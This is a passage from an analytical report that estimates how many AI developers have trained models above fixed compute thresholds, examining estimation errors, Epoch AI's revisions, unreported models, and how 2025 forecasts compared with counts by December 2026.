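A uniform error of this kind is unlikely, because the estimates come from several methods. A bias in one method is more plausible. If every figure inferred from test scores were too high by a factor of 2.2, the method's average error, all twelve organizations would remain in the count. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra would be at 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.6 × 10^25. Mistral Large 2 would fall just below the threshold, but Mistral would remain in the count because the estimate for the first Mistral Large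 comes from its cost.

### Models just below the threshold

Errors can also cause the count to omit organizations that belong in it. The most likely omissions are among the developers of the 22 models that Epoch AI could not rule out as having reached 10^25 FLOP. Some of these models have an estimate whose interval includes the threshold. Others have no estimate, but their high leaderboard rankings and their developers' resources suggest that they may have reached it.

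Two of the 22 are the video models Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, and Seedance, from ByteDance. If Doubao-pro turns out to be too small, Seedance could still put ByteDance in the count. Likely developers of the rest can be inferred from the criteria. Epoch AI says 01.AI's Yi-Lightning was trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, and in the database extract, models from three more companies outside the twelve have estimates close enough to the threshold.

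| Developer | Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Label | Chance of being above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova Pro | 6.0 × 10^24 | Speculative | 0.40 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | Confident | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident | 0.09 |
| 01.AI | Yi-Lightning | "just under" 10^25 | none | under 0.5 |
| Kuaishou | Kling | none | none | under 0.5 |

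The chance that this Alibaba model was trained with compute above the threshold is close to zero, because the company disclosed enough to calculate the figure. Amazon published so little about Nova Pro that the chance it exceeded the threshold is close to even, although the estimate is 40% below it.

The three developers with figures add 0.8 to the expected number, and 01.AI and Kuaishou could add up to one more. The total is then between 10.3 and 12.1, so the original count of twelve is a little high. Organizations wrongly included and those wrongly left out partly cancel out, so the count is more reliable than the list of names.

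For the twelve organizations and the three developers that have figures, the standard deviation of the count is about 1.5, assuming errors are shared within each organization but not between organizations. The count has a roughly 95% probability of being between 8 and 13. It would be 17 only if all five additional developers were above the threshold and none of the twelve was below it.

#### The same problem in 2026

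By summer 2026, more organizations had trained models with close to 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's extract lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April, at 9.7 × 10^24, 3% below the threshold. If that figure covers only pre-training, post-training with a little over 3% as much compute would put DeepSeek above the threshold. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro is at 6.8 × 10^24, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is at 5.8 × 10^24.

The estimates for DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot are all labeled Likely, which gives DeepSeek a 0.49 chance of being above the threshold, Xiaomi 0.39 and Moonshot 0.35. Amazon's chance is 0.40, and Alibaba's is 0.58 for Qwen3-Max, so the expected number of these five companies above the threshold is 2.2. A simple count would include only Alibaba, because the other four estimates are below the threshold. Of those four, DeepSeek is the most likely to be above it, since its estimate is the closest.

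### What happened when Epoch AI revised its estimates

Epoch AI's own corrections show more directly how errors change the counts. The table compares figures from the mid-2025 list with those in the later extract. For Megatron-Turing NLG, the earlier figure comes from the table of compute-intensive models instead.

| Model | Earlier estimate (FLOP) | Later estimate (FLOP) | Later ÷ earlier | Effect on the counts |
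|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 5.9 | OpenAI moves above 10^26 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 0.76 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 0.75 | none |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 1.17 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 0.74 | Microsoft and NVIDIA fall below 10^24 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | none | | Anthropic has no estimate above 10^26 |

Three of the four changes in size were reductions of about a quarter. Whether such a reduction changes the counts depends almost entirely on how close the model was to a threshold. For Grok 3 it made no difference. For Megatron-Turing NLG it removes two organizations from the cumulative count at 10^24, which falls from six to four at the end of 2021 and from 19 to 17 at the end of 2023.

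At 10^26 FLOP, the revisions reversed the positions of OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Organization | Model | Chance from the mid-2025 list | Chance from the later extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 3 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 0.58 | no estimate |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| **Expected number** | | **1.9** | **1.6** |

xAI's chance fell mostly because the estimate's label changed, which raised the assumed error factor from 3 to 10. The evidence seems to support a chance higher than 0.81. Epoch AI uses Grok 3 as an example of a training run of about 100 days. In that time, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers would perform 3.4 × 10^26 operations, very close to the revised estimate. For the total to be below 10^26, the run would have had to last less than a month or use far fewer chips. Grok 4, at 5.0 × 10^26, adds less support than it seems to, because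 xAI presented the two models as having similar amounts of pre-training, so an error in one estimate would probably affect the other.

For Claude Opus 4, the range implied by the Speculative label is too broad because its upper end, 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP, is almost ten times the compute of the largest known training run. Under the narrower range in Epoch AI's notes, the model has about an even chance of being above the threshold, and Anthropic's later disclosure suggests that the chance may be a little lower.

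Adding up the chances for every developer would be a mistake at this threshold. The total for all twelve organizations on the mid-2025 list is 2.8, but nearly 0.5 of that comes from Aramco, Inflection AI, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and there is no other sign that any of them had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. The formula gives them a chance because their labels allow for wide errors, and it doesn't account for how rare runs of that size were in mid-2025.

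### Models missing from the data

None of these calculations covers a model that is absent from the data or has no compute estimate. The gap is largest at 10^23 FLOP. The 324 models that Epoch AI knew of in May 2025 divide as follows:

| Models likely above 10^23 FLOP | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Notable, with a specific compute estimate | 84 | 26% |
| Notable, without a specific estimate | 72 | 22% |
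| Not notable | 168 | 52% |

Counting organizations from the 84 models would miss fewer organizations than models, because one model is enough to include a developer. If each model had a 26% chance of being among the 84, regardless of who made it, a developer with one model would have a 26% chance of appearing, one with five models 78%, and one with ten 95%. In practice, omissions cluster by developer, because a company that keeps its compute secret usually does so for all its models, and a small developer may have no notable model at all. The true shortfall in organizations is therefore larger than this calculation implies.

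Some companies could be missing from the count because outsiders don't know whether they trained a large model. Rahman and colleagues give the examples of Darktrace and McAfee, security companies with proprietary products whose technical details are hard to find. They also suspect that several commercial image generators used a lot of compute, although developers such as Midjourney have typically published no training details. Some of these may not belong in the count, since Stable Diffusion 3, a 2024 image model, reportedly took less than 10^23 FLOP to train.

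Recent years have further gaps. Epoch AI had compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023, and the number of models with figures each year has fallen slightly since 2021. It attributes most of the fall to coverage, since smaller models can take years to collect the citations or users that make them notable, and leading developers publish less than they used to. Models announced in other languages also take longer to find. Rahman and colleagues' automated search covers five of its 15 languages each month, so a model can be three months old before the search reaches it. A count made in December 2026 could easily miss a developer that first crossed a threshold in the autumn.

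The counts omit organizations that have never revealed a large model. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period are likely to be publicly known. This is reasonable for companies that need customers or investors, but less reasonable for a government laboratory or a trading firm that trains a model for its own use. Secret models from OpenAI or Anthropic would not change the cumulative count at 10^25 FLOP, because both organizations are already in it.

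Missing models can only make the counts too low, whereas errors in compute estimates can make them too low or too high. Estimates based on test scores are more likely to be too high, especially for developers that train efficiently, but most of those developers are so far above 10^25 FLOP that this doesn't affect whether they are counted. At 10^23, hundreds of models qualify and most of the notable ones have no specific estimate, so omissions almost certainly outweigh overestimates. At 10^25, the two roughly offset each other in mid-2025. At 10^26, the balance has since shifted toward undercounting, because so few of the largest models released in 2026 have compute estimates.

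## Forecasts made in 2025 of how many models would pass each threshold

In spring 2025, two groups forecast how many AI models would exceed fixed amounts of training compute. Epoch AI expected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and Kumar and Manning expected 24 by the end of 2026. By early December 2026, at most five models had passed that threshold, according to public estimates. Both groups forecast the number of models, which is only an indirect guide to the number of organizations.

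### Epoch AI's projection of May 2025

Epoch AI began with the largest training run of each year. It multiplied the money spent on the hardware, the computing speed that a dollar buys, and the length of the run. For early 2025 it assumed roughly $3 billion of hardware, $24,000 to $48,000 for each H100 with its share of servers and networking, and a run of 100 days. At $36,000 a chip, with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, the result is:

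($3 billion ÷ $36,000) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP

That is somewhat below Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 3, the largest known model at the time. In the median scenario, which continues past trends, the largest training run then grows by a factor of 4.6 each year.

Epoch AI next expressed the compute of each notable model from 2010 to 2024 as a fraction of the largest run's, after allowing for the upward trend. A few models were close to the largest and many were far below it. Epoch AI then adjusted this distribution so that a chosen number of models each year have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. In the median scenario, that number grows by 11% a year and reaches 11 in 2030, which implies about seven in 2026.

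The last input is the number of notable models released each year, which grows by 18% a year in the median scenario. For each model, Epoch AI drew a fraction at random from the distribution and multiplied it by the compute of the largest run. It then counted the models above the threshold. It repeated this with different values for the uncertain inputs to get a range.

The count accelerates mainly because the threshold is fixed while the largest run grows. In early 2025, a model needed more than a third of the largest run's compute to pass 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run grew 4.6-fold per year, it would reach about 6 × 10^27 FLOP after two years, and a model would need less than 2% of that to pass.

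Epoch AI also ran a conservative and an aggressive scenario:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models above a tenth of the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| **Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027** | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
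| **Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030** | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The aggressive scenario is hard to believe for 2030 because training all its models would take about 700 gigawatts of power, roughly the highest published forecast for all the world's data centers. The median scenario would take about 50 gigawatts. For the first few years, the counts depend less on power than on how many developers build models close to the largest. Epoch AI found that its early counts above 10^26 FLOP were more sensitive to that input than to any other, and that input's historical trend is weak.

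Epoch AI tested the method by fitting it to data up to 2022 and predicting the number of new models in 2024. Across the four highest thresholds, the predictions were off by five models on average. With data only up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. These are decent results, but for the test Epoch AI extended the past trend in training compute directly instead of calculating compute from spending, hardware and time. The test therefore provides little evidence on whether more spending on hardware would keep producing larger runs.

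### Kumar and Manning's forecast of April 2025

Kumar and Manning started from the total compute available for AI instead of the largest training run. They expected that total to grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of 3.4 from Romeo Dean's compute forecast for the AI 2027 project and 6.3 from the growth in training compute among notable models from 2017 to 2023. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight of the other, a choice they call subjective.

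They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after. To divide it among models of different sizes, they used a regularity in the 2017–2023 data:

share of compute spent on models of size m or smaller = (m ÷ largest model)^k

The exponent k has been between about 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute account for 90% of the total compute, models with between a hundredth and a tenth account for 9%, and so on. Kumar and Manning drew models at random within each tenfold band until the models' compute added up to that band's share, and ran the forecast 1,000 times.

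The number of models depends heavily on the largest model's share of the year's training compute. If that share is half, the top band can hold only five or six average-sized models, compared with more than 50 if it is 5%. Excluding 2018 as an outlier, the share has historically ranged from about 10% to 46%, so Kumar and Manning let it range from 5% to 50%.

The two forecasts for 10^26 FLOP are close at first and then separate. All the counts are cumulative.

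| End of year | Epoch AI, median | Kumar and Manning, median | Kumar and Manning, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | 7 | 3 to 11 |
| 2026 | about 30 | 24 | 12 to 38 |
| 2027 | 80 | 47 | 27 to 81 |
| 2028 | | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| 2029 | 235 | | |

Kumar and Manning forecast 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, with an interval of 51 to 119, and 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. The early agreement with Epoch AI only mildly supports either forecast, because both groups took their trends from Epoch AI's notable models.

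Kumar and Manning's own check is also weaker than it looks. They set their model's parameters using data from 2020 to 2023, the same years for which their 90% intervals contain every actual count they compared. They also fixed the size of 2024's largest model in advance, which made it easier to predict the count for the end of that year. They got 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, against 21 to 24 on different versions of Epoch AI's list.

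### What can be counted by December 2026

The models with a public estimate above 10^26 FLOP are Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) cites the New York Times as reporting that OpenAI used nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations to train GPT-6 Astra, fifty million times the 18 quintillion used for GPT-1. Multiplying the last two numbers gives about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, almost twice the estimate for Grok 4. The figure is second-hand, but even if it is several times too high, OpenAI would still belong in the 2026 count at 10^26.

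Four of the five models came out in 2025, which put the count near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of that year. A year later, the total of five is well below their lower limit of 12 and half of what Epoch AI projected in its conservative scenario.

The forecast for 10^25 FLOP may have been much more accurate. Epoch AI listed 33 models in mid-2025. At the early-2025 pace, that list would have grown to about 50 by the end of the year, slightly above Kumar and Manning's median of 45. Nobody has published a comparable list for December 2026, but reaching their lower limit of 51 for that date would have taken only 18 more models from all developers in the year and a half after mid-2025, and fewer would be surprising.

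Simpler extrapolations predicted the size of the largest run fairly well. Rahman and colleagues calculated in 2024 that if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year and 10^27 FLOP by 2026. Grok 3 passed 10^26 FLOP less than two months late, and GPT-6 Astra, if its figure is right, fell just short of 10^27. In late 2025, Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that he did not expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027, which also fits the evidence so far.

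### Fewer large runs or fewer disclosed ones

Epoch AI says it generally adds major models to the database within two weeks, so delays can't explain much of the gap at 10^26 FLOP. The missing models must either lack a compute estimate or never have been trained at that scale.

Developers certainly had the hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers were using in December 2025:

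| Developer | Capacity, in H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The total is about 6.1 million H100s. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, they could perform 10^26 operations in about half a day. A tenth of this capacity would have been enough for more than 70 runs of that size in 2026, even if none of the five had added any chips.

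Spending has also outpaced Epoch AI's conservative scenario. Epoch AI says the New Carlisle data center cost $35 billion, more than the $30 billion of hardware that the scenario allows for the largest run in 2030. The comparison is rough because the $35 billion covers more than chips. But the assumption that developers would use a cluster of that size for a single training run seems to have been wrong. The projection implies that the largest run would be near 6 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, about seven times the highest public figure.

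Much of the capacity went to uses other than final training runs. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments, not final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, less than a quarter of the company's compute went into final runs, well below the 40% that Kumar and Manning assumed.

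The most direct evidence of fewer large runs is Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Some releases may also share a run. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 trained for longer, and suggests that Opus 5.0 could be an earlier stage of Opus 5.5. Each pair would probably count as one model in Epoch AI's projection, even if Anthropic published every figure.

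Missing disclosure still accounts for part of the gap, most clearly for Google. If Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each completed three to five distinct runs above the threshold since early 2025, which is a guess, the total would be 12 to 20. In that case, 7 to 15 models would be missing from the count for lack of an estimate, and Epoch AI's median of 30 would be too high by another 10 to 18. The two causes would be similar in size, and the total would fall within the lower part of Kumar and Manning's forecast interval.

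Only the shortage of training runs counts against the forecasters' view of AI development. Epoch AI set out to forecast how many models would qualify for its notable subset, whether or not their compute is known. But it estimated growth in the number of models from those with a compute figure. It therefore assumed that outsiders would still be able to estimate compute about as often as before.

### Why the number of organizations rises more slowly

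Epoch AI suggests forecasting the number of developers as future work because it would help show how competitive AI development will become. Kumar and Manning come closer to such a forecast by considering the share of compute used to train the largest model, which limits how many developers can train one of that size. At most two developers can do so in a year if the share is 50%, and at most 20 if it is 5%.

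They gave more weight to small shares because they expected more developers at the largest scale, citing xAI, Inflection AI and Mistral AI as recent arrivals. Without that adjustment, their median forecast for the end of 2026 would be 21 models above 10^26 FLOP instead of 24, and 67 above 10^25 instead of 77. Of the three companies, only xAI is known to have since trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

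Actual numbers of organizations can be compared with models only at 10^25 FLOP, using Epoch AI's list:

| Date | Models | Organizations | Models per organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| End of 2024 | 21 | 11 | 1.9 |
| June 2025 | 33 | 12 | 2.8 |

The ratio of models to organizations rises because a growing share of new models come from organizations already counted. The 17 new models in 2024 added eight organizations to the count, while the 12 in early 2025 added only Huawei.

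Dividing a model forecast by the latest ratio would therefore give too many organizations. For Kumar and Manning's forecast of 77 models at the end of 2026, it gives 28. If newcomers kept arriving at the early-2025 rate of one for every 12 models, the 44 additional models would add about four organizations, for a total of 16. This total is much closer to the 12 or 13 organizations that can be named. The early-2025 rate is based on a single newcomer, though, and could rise as training with 10^25 FLOP becomes cheaper for developers just below that threshold, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi.

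A few developers could train many models above 10^26 FLOP. For example, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI could have produced all 30 models in Epoch AI's median projection by training seven or eight each.
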